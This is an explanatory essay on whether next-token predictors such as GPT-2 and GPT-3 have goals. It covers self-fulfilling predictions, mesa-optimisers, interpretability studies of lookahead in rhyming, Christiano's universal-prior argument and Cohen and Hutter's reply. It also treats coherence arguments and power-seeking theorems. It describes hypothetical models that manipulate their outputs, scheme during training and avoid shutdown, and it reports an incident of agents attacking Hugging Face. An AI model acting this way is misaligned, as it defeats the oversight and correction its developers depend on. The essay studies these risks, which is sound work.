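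The commenter interstice replied that this would be a mistake in probability. If an article about pyrite is certain to follow the answer "pyrite", the probabilities of all the possible pyrite articles must add up to the probability of "pyrite". Difficulty in guessing which article will follow therefore doesn't make "pyrite" a less likely answer.

The mistake could still come from a search routine that people add on top of the network, which can favour predictable text even when the network's probabilities are entirely accurate. Suppose "pyrite" has a probability of 0.6, spread evenly over 1,000 possible articles, and "hematite" has a probability of 0.4, spread evenly over 10. Each pyrite article then has a probability of 0.0006, and each hematite article 0.04. A routine that searches for the single most probable long continuation will choose hematite. A routine that samples, drawing one word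 at a time, will choose pyrite 60 per cent of the time, which is why interstice recommended sampling.

Byrnes accepted the logic but doubted that a practical system would always follow it, since people often don't. Someone who thinks X is likely and Y is unlikely, then learns that X reliably causes Y, should usually raise their estimate of Y, but many people lower their estimate of X instead. A system that made this error about its own answer would be choosing the answer partly for its effects.

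He also worried about unintended interaction. A system might come to believe that if it "predicts" a plea for help from inside a computer chip that demands zeros, somebody will start feeding it zeros. The plea would be a terrible guess at how a sentence about a new EU law continues, but the long run of zeros after it would be very easy to predict. Here interstice relied on gradient descent. If a model predicts a law about potatoes and the text has a law about corn, training pushes it toward corn. The plea would lower accuracy at the point where it occurred, so training would discourage it there, even if it made the later text easier to predict.

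Byrnes answered that he expected the manipulation to come from habits that training rewards, such as looking for patterns everywhere, including in the system's own processing, and working out the larger context of a passage. He did not expect training to reward the manipulation itself. Another commenter thought that a system which learns only the probability of the next token given the earlier ones has no information to gain by looking ahead. A system that fills gaps in the middle of a text, or searches for explanations of what it has read, might gain some, but the commenter was not convinced that training would encourage strategic behavior even then.

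The disagreement was partly about what people should want from a predictor. One participant pointed out that "You aren't going to think about ice cream" becomes false when someone reads it, and suggested that useful predictions should remain true after the system makes them. Byrnes preferred a system that doesn't consider the effects of its output. He said that a system that chooses an output partly for the effects it foresees is a goal-seeking agent, and its designers have to make sure it has the right goal. He admitted that he kept changing his mind about what goal a manipulative predictor would pursue.

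His possible remedies included fixing the data in advance, resetting the network between an answer and the text it leads to, and training the system in complete isolation. He was most troubled by the possibility that a system with no experience of interaction would work out, from general knowledge, that it was an AI and that people use AIs interactively. He did not know whether any of this happens in models with GPT-2's design, and he asked readers to find out by experiment. He later added a note to his original post saying he was no longer excited about the approach.

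These doubts weaken the general claim more than they weaken the case of GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI trained both models on existing text, and their outputs did not determine what text they were trained on next. The protection comes from this setup rather than from prediction itself, so a developer loses it by continuing to train a model on material that its own answers bring in, even if the loss function stays the same.

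### The graphing calculator

Byrnes assumed that it makes sense to ask whether a predictor has a goal. In 2020 a participant on LessWrong questioned this. Writers on alignment discussed an AI's goals, utility function and ability to deceive, but the participant saw none of these in GPT-3, only a huge model for predicting text, and thought someone should show that such concepts apply before relying on them. One reply was that GPT-3 was far too stupid to simulate its operators and persuade them to free it, and that safety research is meant to prepare for smarter systems.

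Another commenter responded with a deliberately silly comparison. Suppose someone warned you that your graphing calculator is safe only because it is too stupid to realise that murdering you would help it multiply numbers, and that a later model will kill you if companies keep improving calculators without aligning their goals. The commenter found it hard to say exactly what is wrong with this warning, but suspected the words "goals" and "stupidity", and wondered whether some of the talk about GPT-3 had the same fault. The commenter thought larger versions would write text that was less and less surprising to find on the internet, and that the dangers would come mainly from misuse or from people building something more dangerous on top of them.

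The reply was that we know how a calculator works. Engineers programmed its calculations directly, so we can be confident that neither it nor the next version will have goals or much of a model of the world. GPT-3's weights came from training instead, and nobody could tell from them what the network does. According to the reply, all anyone knew was that training had favoured correct predictions. GPT-3 might therefore already have goals, or might acquire them if it were made larger and trained on more data. The reply's writer was fairly confident that larger versions would have a very good model of the world, but rather uncertain whether they would have goals.

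That is a good answer to the analogy, but it is not a positive reason to expect goals. Not knowing what program the network contains is a reason to stay undecided about whether it has them. The calculator comparison is also partly right, because making a calculator a million times faster would not make it dangerous. "Too stupid" is therefore a good explanation of why a system is harmless only if the system has an aim that more intelligence would serve.

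The participant who had started the discussion made a more worrying comparison, to animal breeding. Selecting hens for egg production can produce hens that kill their cage-mates, which nobody intended. Presumably an aggressive hen does well because she gains at her rivals' expense. If Byrnes is right, a predictor trained on fixed text can't gain in a similar way, because nothing it does to the world can improve its score. The comparison would fit better if the model's outputs affected its later training data.

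### Ngo's six marks of agency

In September 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo listed six abilities that together make a system goal-directed: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Each comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. He did not think it helped to define an agent as something that maximises a utility function, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. GPT-3 would count as an agent under that definition if we assigned the highest utility to whatever text it actually writes. Ngo did not score GPT-3 on his six abilities, but enough was known about it in 2020 to do so roughly.

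Ngo uses "self-awareness" to mean understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it. He thought an advanced language model might have a sophisticated picture of the world that did not include the model itself. Someone in the calculator discussion quoted an impressive passage, picked from several attempts, in which GPT-3 wrote about itself and then wrote that it had been lying. But Amanda Askell had found that GPT-3 could also write as Sarah or Bob, so first-person text is poor evidence that the model connects any description with its own operation.

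Planning means considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. GPT-3 could write out a plan without comparing it with others. The LessWrong user bmg proposed in *All of bmg's Comments + Replies* that planners can improve their decisions without any more learning. For example, a chess player may see an obvious move, imagine how the game would go, and find a better one. Gwern Branwen replied that search adds less than people think, since much of the benefit comes after examining relatively few positions. GPT-3 performs the same fixed series of calculations for every token and can spend longer on a hard one only by writing intermediate steps into the text. Its design therefore gives it little ability to improve a decision by thinking longer, though some planning might fit inside the fixed series.

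Consequentialism means choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes. A character in GPT-3's text may do this, but OpenAI gave the model no outcomes to value, and its test results can be explained without assuming it values any. GPT-3 also falls short on scale, the degree to which a system's choices depend on effects far away or far in the future. It can take in at most 2,048 tokens and keeps no memory between conversations, so it would have trouble keeping track of a long project. However, Ngo warned that goals learned on small tasks can grow larger, as human ambitions have.

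Coherence, the fifth mark, requires a system to be internally unified behind the plan it judges best. Ngo explained in the comments that the system doesn't have to keep one goal forever, but must keep it for more than a few minutes. Askell's Sarah and Bob count against GPT-3 here too. GPT-3 does best on flexibility, since it adjusts quickly to new instructions and examples. But Ngo meant adapting a plan to changed circumstances, and it is not clear that GPT-3 has a plan to adapt.

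GPT-3 therefore seems much less agentic than people or most animals, and somewhat more agentic than a calculator. Ngo thought the gap with people and animals might persist as models improved. He regarded agency as a set of six capabilities that training has to select for, and he could imagine language models that had none of them but could answer questions no human can. He noted that the human visual system does very useful processing but is not very goal-directed on its own.

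He also gave the opposing argument that humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended world, and that it may be difficult to train an AI for advanced intellectual work without similar pressures. He thought it was very uncertain which kind of training would work best.

### Goals in training, behaviour and computation

Ngo separated what designers or evolution selected a system to do well from what the system itself wants. Insects can sustain complicated societies without understanding them, because evolution gave them the right instincts. In the same way, training selected GPT-3 for accurate prediction, but it does not follow that GPT-3 wants to predict accurately. The claim that it has no goals can mean any of the following:

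- Its training never rewarded an output for the output's effect on later text or on the world.
- Over many situations, it does not behave as if it were selecting outputs to bring about a particular outcome.
- Its internal computation does not represent an outcome and search for outputs that would achieve it.

Byrnes's argument establishes the claim about training, as long as the designers have fixed the data. The claim follows from the training objective, so no experiment on the finished model is needed.

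The argument makes the claim about behaviour likely, at least for text similar to the training data, because a good predictor matches the frequencies in the data and does not steer. But gradient descent corrects a model only on its training texts, so two networks could give the same probabilities for all of those texts and different ones for a new prompt. Researchers would have to test for this, for example by putting a model in an interactive version of the two-word case and checking whether it wrote B less than 80 per cent of the time. Even then, they could test only some of the situations in which the model might be used.

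The argument establishes very little about internal computation. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so training cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same probabilities in different ways. Byrnes's point about useless habits disappearing at random applies to a search for easier data, which would not help in training, but other kinds of search might help. Web records of chess games contain moves by strong players, and one way to predict such a move is to work out which moves are good. A network that did this would be choosing moves for their effects in the game, although it might have no aim concerning the effects of its own text. Worries about mesa-optimisers concern what such internal computation could become. So do worries about the "universal prior", a rule that favours the simplest programs that fit the data and might thereby favour programs containing agents.

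## Could a text predictor plan ahead all the same?

A network might learn to plan because planning helps it predict. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and co-authors described the more general possibility that gradient descent, itself a search, could find a network that also searches. Such a network, which they called a mesa-optimiser, goes through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

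They worried that its objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on, since many objectives can produce good outputs on the training data.

A text predictor would be dangerous in this way only if training produced an internal search and that search had a goal beyond predicting text accurately. In 2020, people arguing about GPT-3 mostly disagreed about whether training would produce a search at all.

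### Maxwell's case for lookahead

That year the LessWrong user orthonormal wrote in the post "Developmental Stages of GPTs" that GPT-3, unlike GPT-2, doesn't lose track of a plot, but can't plan its way to a satisfying ending. Orthonormal added that they would be somewhat surprised if GPT-4 had the same problem.

In September John Maxwell, another forum user, suggested how a predictor might acquire that kind of foresight. He imagined a model continuing a poem about cheeses. The most probable next word is "orange", but hardly anything rhymes with it, so a program that always takes the most probable word will soon get stuck. Beam search is a routine that people can add to a model to avoid such dead ends. With a beam width of two, it keeps the two most probable partial continuations, extends each with every possible next word, and again keeps the two most probable. In the poem it would find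 many good continuations that begin with "marigold" and few that begin with "orange".

Maxwell then applied this to training. Suppose we run beam search on an ordinary GPT, note which words the best continuations begin with, and average the results with the model's own probabilities. Real poets avoid "orange" too, so the average should predict the poem better than the model alone. Where it does, gradient descent will push the weights toward the better prediction, and one way for a network to make that prediction is to do something like beam search internally.

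He thought a transformer, the kind of network used in GPT-2 and GPT-3, might be able to do this. It has a fixed number of layers, which rules out methods that need many steps in sequence. Beam search needs comparatively few, although the number of layers would still limit how far ahead the model could search.

Maxwell worried that the network might use this ability for other things. A web page might contain a chess problem in which Black must win in six moves against the best defence. A network that can look ahead in text could search for games that Black wins, and training would favour this because it helps predict the printed solution. Maxwell called this "spontaneous internal planning" and said nobody knew where else it might appear. One of his remedies was to skip any training update that moved the model toward the predictions of its beam-search version. But he admitted that lookahead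 might seldom be useful, and that learning which words are easy to rhyme might be simpler.

The user nostalgebraist doubted that lookahead would help much, and compared predicting text to predicting the weather. Even the best possible forecast gets worse quickly with distance, so a predictor that is extremely good a few words ahead is little better than chance several times further ahead. This is partly because people write to tell readers something they could not have worked out from the beginning, and partly because the model isn't told who wrote the text or for whom. In chess there is a best move to find, whereas a language model has to predict what one unknown author does next. Even "orange" could be right if the author was making Maxwell's point about rhymes, though in Maxwell's own post the text continued at that point with an ellipsis.

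Maxwell replied that lookahead only has to be better than nothing, not accurate. He also thought a model could learn a lot about the author, since a person's name at the top of a post makes it far more likely that they wrote it. Nostalgebraist's argument is therefore a better reason to expect short lookahead than to expect none. Rhyme makes a writer's choice ten words ahead unusually easy to guess.

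### The probability of "an"

A commenter called capybaralet had a more basic objection, that the correct probability for the next token already takes later text into account. Suppose a sentence is about to name a fruit, with the article directly before the noun. The noun will be "apple" with probability 0.7 and "pear" with probability 0.3. Then

P(an) = P(an | apple) × P(apple) + P(an | pear) × P(pear) = 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7

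A model that gives "an" a probability of 0.7 as the next word would not improve its prediction by looking ahead to the noun. If simulating the possible continuations changed that probability on average, the probability must have been wrong already.

Maxwell agreed that lookahead can't improve a perfect predictor, but he was thinking of an imperfect one during training. If a model gives "an" a probability of q, its average loss on that word is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.61 when q is 0.7, so a model that starts at 0.5 would lower its loss by working out which noun is coming. As in the earlier example with the words A and B, training favours anticipating later text but not steering toward text that is easier to predict.

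Nostalgebraist saw no reason for the network to be divided into a simple predictor and a search that corrects it, since the search would use many parameters for little benefit. Capybaralet thought estimating the right probability in a single pass might sometimes involve approximating beam search, but was not concerned unless the lookahead began to include things outside the program, such as the hardware or people. By this point the participants were disagreeing about what gradient descent finds in practice, which arguments about ideal probabilities cannot settle.

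One reader therefore ran an informal test on GPT-3, based on the choice between "a" and "an". The reader concluded that GPT-3 probably does look ahead, and later posted a second version intended to fix the logic of the first. Any test of this kind is limited because it examines only the model's output. A network may write "an" because it has already selected "apple", or because it has learned that answers to a certain sort of question usually begin with "an", without representing any particular noun. People outside OpenAI could not look inside GPT-3 to find out which explanation was correct.

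Another commenter thought GPT-3 looked ahead very often, perhaps always, but not by beam search. The commenter suggested that the network chooses each word to fit concepts that span many words, such as the rhythm of a sentence or an unfinished idiom. Maxwell called these learned heuristics and found them much less worrying than a search, because a network can't easily reuse a heuristic for idioms to plan something else. The commenter was not sure the distinction was sound, since a transformer seems to evaluate several possibilities in parallel and pick the best. Because knowledge of nearly every subject helps predict text, GPT-3 might already do this when asked how to fix an oil leak. Maxwell agreed that mesa-optimisation was probably a matter of degree.

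He also suggested training a GPT to predict the best routes in travelling-salesman puzzles, where rules of thumb don't work very well, to see whether it learned to search.

### Rabbits and habits

Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside networks, have since tested for lookahead directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The paper's case closest to Maxwell's is a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

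The model might have improvised, writing sensible words and choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line. Anthropic reports that its researchers had guessed roughly this. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable word or idea. They traced which features promoted which others, leading to the word "rabbit". They then suppressed or strengthened particular features in the original model and looked at what it wrote.

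Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by promoting features for comparisons, which led to "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote toward "habit" and structured the line differently. Adding a feature for "green" made the line end on "green", but only when they added it at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

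This is much better evidence than the GPT-3 test, because the researchers changed the suspected plan and the text changed with it. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The stand-in also reproduces the original imperfectly. The most important limit for the argument about GPT-3 is that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product, was trained further after its next-token training, so its planning might have come from that later training.

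Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, said that even a pure next-token model has an incentive to plan ahead. In a comment reproduced with *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, he gave another example of choosing between "a" and "an", in which Claude answers "An astronomer" when asked what you call someone who studies the stars. Olah called this "very, very small scale planning".

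### Tests on base models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that the evidence from Claude came from a few persuasive examples in one closed model, so nobody else could reproduce it. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all in both a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

Their simpler method started with 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families. To switch a poem from one family to another, they took the average difference in the network's activity between the two sets of lines and added it, slightly magnified, at a single token near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward the rhyme family of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except in the models that were worst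 at rhyming, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one.

Maar and colleagues also checked whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the last word again. Even with no first line to rhyme with, every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so something in the second line's earlier words was leading to the rhyme. Models with instruction training rhymed better, but the base models showed the effect too. The researchers concluded that implicit planning is universal and begins in models with about a billion parameters, which are smaller than GPT-2.

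"Planning" may be too strong a word for much of this. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined three families of open models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. They then replaced that activity to test whether the rhyme depended on it. It did only in Gemma-3-27B, where five components carried about 90 per cent of the effect. All the other models kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line as they wrote, and changing their activity at the line break made almost no difference.

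The two findings are compatible. Maar and colleagues' steering worked consistently only at the last word of the first line. A network that keeps drawing on that word will write toward a new rhyme after being steered there, whether or not it has stored a plan. Its words suit an ending it has not yet written, so it looks ahead in some sense. But Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to pick "rabbit" in advance and hold on to it, and such a network may never do that. Ma and Rui's results are also a warning about method, because finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it.

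*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes that word and also shapes the text leading up to it. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, those that planned had features for a word such as "accountant", and these features caused them to write "an" instead of "a". The GPT-3 test was meant to detect this kind of effect but could not show it. The ability increased with model size. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

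Planning also appears in code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming problems. It hypothesized that instruction training would strengthen planning because it introduces multi-step objectives. The base model still planned in many cases but failed in characteristic ways. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, both versions planned toward the correct next part of the formula, but the base version also planned toward a minus sign that led to a wrong answer. Instruction training seems to have improved the model's choice between plans more than it created the ability to plan.

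Training on prediction can therefore produce some lookahead, as Maxwell expected, but only over a short range, as nostalgebraist expected. None of these experiments used GPT-3, which is many times larger than the open models but also older, so the results are not a reliable guide to how much GPT-3 planned.

### A line of verse and an outcome in the world

Writing toward a rhyme and pursuing an outcome in the world both involve working out what comes later in order to choose what comes now. One commenter thought the Claude results suggested "a much more typical, and potentially agentic mind", but that conclusion goes well beyond the experiments.

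Representing "rabbit" before the end of the line would help a text predictor, because people who write a first line about grabbing a carrot often end the next line with "rabbit" and choose earlier words that lead up to it. An accurate predictor that planned its lines would still produce "rabbit" only as often as people do, and its plan would concern which word ends the line, not how the line affects readers. In Richard Ngo's terms, this is a small amount of planning without consequentialism, because it doesn't involve comparing the value of outcomes.

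Evidence that a model had a goal in the world could be, for example, that it chose "habit" more often than writers do because of what its readers then did, and that it found another way to get the same result when researchers blocked the word. The rhyme experiments did not test for this. The injections are, if anything, weak evidence against a fixed aim, since Claude 3.5 Haiku usually built its line to end in "green" when the researchers supplied that word, even though this ruined the rhyme.

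The same result gives some support to Maxwell's worry about reuse. A mechanism that can write toward almost any word is fairly general, and a stronger model might have one that can plan toward almost any result described in its prompt, though it would still need a source for that target.

### Reasoners inside the predictor

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how a very strong predictor might get its targets from hostile reasoners inside it. His argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so one that is ten bits shorter starts with 1,024 times the weight. These starting weights are called the universal prior. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

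Some fairly short programs might simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings might guess that predictors elsewhere are running programs like theirs. They could then broadcast data that matches what such a predictor has seen, such as a record of human behaviour on Earth, so that it comes to rely on their program. They could then insert a well-timed false prediction that served their interests, for example one that led people to build an AI the beings controlled. Christiano considered this possible for advanced AI, but not likely.

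Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in AI Magazine, reject this argument and five others about systems trained to imitate humans. Michael Cohen is a researcher at Berkeley and Marcus Hutter works at Google DeepMind. They point out that the beings have to choose which worlds to broadcast from, presumably worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A rival program could sample from the same worlds without any beings in it. The lengths of the two programs are roughly:

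- without beings: e + w + d
- with beings: b + w + d

Here e is the number of bits needed to describe important and exploitable worlds, w the number needed to pick out our world from among them, and d the number needed to specify where in our world the data comes from. Describing beings who would broadcast from such worlds takes b bits. Since both programs' lengths include w and d, the beings' program has 2^−(b − e) times the weight of the other program. If b is 20 bits larger than e, its weight is about one millionth of the other's.

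Christiano had suggested that the beings could do better because specifying where the data comes from takes many bits. In the preprint of their paper, Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings have to specify it too. They also expect b to be larger than e, because intelligence alone would not lead beings to spend resources on a scheme whose success they could never check. This expectation is the weakest part of the reply, since nobody has measured either number. Simple laws of physics might take few bits to write down, and beings who evolved under them could work out for themselves which worlds were important, which would make b small.

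The argument barely applies to GPT-2 or GPT-3 in any case. Gradient descent does not try every program, and the fixed series of calculations these networks perform for each token is too small to simulate a civilisation.

### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Their main argument is that a system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training a system to imitate humans pushes it away from such behaviour, so anyone who predicts that behaviour needs a careful argument.

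Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a predictor must contain something that can plan in order to imitate people who plan, and that the best plan for most goals is to gain control over humanity first. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan rather lazily, and that this is the kind of planning an imitator needs. A planning routine also needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If an imitator uses the routine to work out which emails a fictional businesswoman would send, it produces a prediction about her emails but doesn't send them. The rhyme experiments fit this description fairly well, on a tiny scale.

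Hubinger and co-authors had described something harder to detect, a network with a goal of its own that behaves well in training so that gradient descent will leave the goal alone, and then pursues it once people put the network to use. Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in that paper concerned reinforcement learning, and they give two reasons why the story transfers badly to imitation:

- The scheming part would have to believe that it is running on a computer on Earth, and that its outputs will one day affect the world. Predicting people requires knowledge of the world, but it does not require a model of how the network's own computation changes it.
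- Somewhere in the network another part must be working out what a human would do. During training, the scheming part does nothing except approve that answer. Cohen and Hutter remark that "a rock could do that", so gradient descent should put those weights to better use.

They say the second reason is not conclusive. It depends on how thoroughly gradient descent removes parts that contribute nothing, which is an empirical question.

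One critic of the main argument pointed out that there is no data on what a person would do with sudden power over everyone else, so a faithful imitation of a human might not be safe in that position. A defender answered that there would probably be many imitators, that none would become all-powerful overnight, and that few people would want human extinction even if they had such power. The critic also expected imitation to be safe, but mainly because it was unlikely to give an AI that much power.

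The limit on a predictor's power may also limit its usefulness. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how people might use predictors safely, says there is no reason to expect a system trained purely to imitate to exceed the people it imitates. The paper suggests that a predictor might do somewhat better if asked about more capable people who could exist in the future, though never better than the best conceivable human.

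Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers systems trained only to imitate. They are much less optimistic about adding rewards. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025), written with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, they examine the common practice of training a language model by reinforcement learning while penalising it for departing too far from a base model. They warn that the penalty does not reliably prevent bad behaviour, even when the base model is only a predictor.

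## Which arguments about AI risk were said not to apply?

If a text predictor has no goal in the world, that counts against some arguments about AI risk but not others. After GPT-2, writers mainly applied this objection to four older arguments: that a capable AI will be a utility maximiser, that it will seek power whatever its goal is, that it will resist having its goal changed, and that it will carry out a badly stated goal to the letter. The last was disputed the longest because it concerns what an AI knows as well as what it wants.

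### Coherence and the utility maximiser

Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it has an apple, a trader can swap that for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for the original apple. The AI ends up with the same apple and three fewer pennies.

Decision theorists have turned examples like this into theorems. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns choices between gambles. If someone's choices obey a few axioms, we can assign a number, or utility, to every outcome so that the person always chooses the gamble with the highest average utility. Writers on AI risk called results of this kind coherence arguments and reasoned from them roughly as follows:

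1. A system that breaks the axioms is using a dominated strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation does better.
2. A highly capable AI will not use dominated strategies.
3. It will therefore behave as a maximiser of expected utility.
4. A maximiser of expected utility pursues outcomes in the world.

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Berkeley, objected to the fourth step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history of behaviour above every other. For example, a robot that twitches at random perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, but nobody would say the robot has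 a goal. The forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the objection to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. The post describes the objection as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Shah later added another reason for suspicion. If an AI could predict everything with certainty, it would have no gambles to consider, and the theorem would require little more than that an AI that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Such an AI could presumably still be dangerous, but it is hard to believe that the danger would follow from its consistent ranking.

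Gurkenglas claimed in 2019 that GPT-2 pointed to a superintelligence that need not be a utility maximiser. Shah's objection means that this claim needs rewording. GPT-2 does maximise some utility function, as the robot does, but we can't predict from this what it will do. The risk argument assumes, without stating it, that the utility function is about outcomes in the world, and this assumption does not hold for a predictor. Shah was not writing about language models, and he did not conclude that AI was safe. He thought people would probably build goal-directed agents anyway, but he considered the reasons for expecting this to be intuitions rather than theorems.

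Katja Grace disagreed with him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that coherence arguments do imply a pressure toward goal-directed behaviour, by which she meant consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

One commenter on Shah's post argued that the pressure toward coherence comes from training. Reinforcement learning grades a system on later outcomes, so it will weed out a system that trades fruit in circles, even one that prefers to do so. The commenter cited the July 2026 incident in which, as OpenAI later reported, a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about their own histories would have been too incoherent to do this. Another commenter replied that the argument for danger has two parts, first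 that the agent has preferences about outcomes, and second that a very competent agent with such preferences will behave dangerously. Training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first part, but that reason does not come from the coherence theorems, which had been Shah's point.

I think the second commenter is right. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on fixed text and never graded an output by what happened afterwards, so the pressure the first commenter described was absent. Shah later considered goal-directed systems more likely than he had in 2018, because he thought reinforcement learning with large networks had a better chance of leading to general AI.

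### Instrumental convergence

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that it hardly matters which goal an AI has. An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake. Bostrom claimed that certain means would raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. The usual examples are money, computing power and continued existence. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an AI that turns the planet and its people into computing hardware to prove a mathematical conjecture.

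In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom put into one sentence. Goal Realization is the claim that some means would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI risks human extinction needs a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this third claim.

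The argument would fail at an earlier step for a pure predictor than for a scrupulous agent. Thorstad's bank customer has goals that money would serve, but holds back because of other goals. If a predictor has no final goal, money and survival can't help it achieve one. Steven Byrnes made roughly this claim about self-supervised learning in 2019. Thorstad mentions in passing that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that AI systems have goals and optimise for them. He says this may not be obvious, but accepts it so that he can attack the argument elsewhere.

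Omohundro's motivating example was a chess program. One sceptic observed that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without ever trying to shut down other programs to free up computing power. A commenter replied that a chess program might do so by accident. It stores the lines of play it explores in memory, and if it uses up the memory, the operating system may shut down other programs to make room. The chess program can then explore further and win more games. Training that rewards winning could therefore strengthen a habit of filling the memory, even though the program has no information about other programs. This mechanism is hypothetical and requires a reward for winning, but it shows that acquiring resources need not involve any understanding.

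### Avoiding shutdown three times in four

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) express part of Bostrom's thesis mathematically. They describe an agent's surroundings as a set of states, with rules for how each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They ask what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

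The simplest interesting case has two actions. One action shuts the agent down, and it stays in that state for ever. The other leads to a choice among three outcomes, A, B and C, and the agent stays in whichever it picks. Suppose that only these four end states matter and that we draw their rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have no chance of occurring. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown has the highest reward one time in four, and A, B or C has it the other three times. The optimal policy avoids shutdown whenever one of those three is best, so

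P(avoiding shutdown is optimal) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

With n alternatives to shutdown, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is n/(n + 1). With 999 alternatives, it is 99.9 per cent. This is because the alternatives outnumber shutdown, which is a single outcome, and not because the agent dislikes being shut down.

Turner and colleagues also compared each reward function with its rearrangements, to avoid relying on a particular distribution of rewards. Four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the largest reward in 6 of these and another state gets it in 18, which is again a ratio of three to one. The ratio is the same for any four different numbers, however they were chosen.

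Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the best reward an agent can obtain, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward at shutdown is 1/2. An agent that avoids shutdown can choose the best of three outcomes, which averages 3/4, so avoiding shutdown gives it more power. They apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost can end the game at once but a living player can reach thousands of situations. For most reward functions, a player who maximises average reward over the long run avoids dying immediately, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

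The result is about proportions of reward functions, but AI developers do not choose them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it may still be hard to specify a reward that does not favour harmful power-seeking. The theorems also concern optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, and real systems are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

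None of this applies to a system that has no reward over outcomes. Suppose GPT-3 is continuing a story in which an operator asks a robot either to shut itself down or to choose one of three jobs. If the robot shuts down in 60 per cent of comparable stories, a good predictor assigns shutdown a probability of 0.6. If most of the comparable stories are thrillers about rebellious machines, the probability might be 0.1. These probabilities depend on how people write. The earlier figure of three in four came from asking which of four rewards was largest, and the predictor has no such rewards.

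The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a predictor either to avoid shutdown or to accept it. If we supplied the missing reward, as Shah did for the twitching robot, we would be picking it to fit the behaviour, and a calculation about rewards drawn at random would not apply to it.

### Resisting a change of goals

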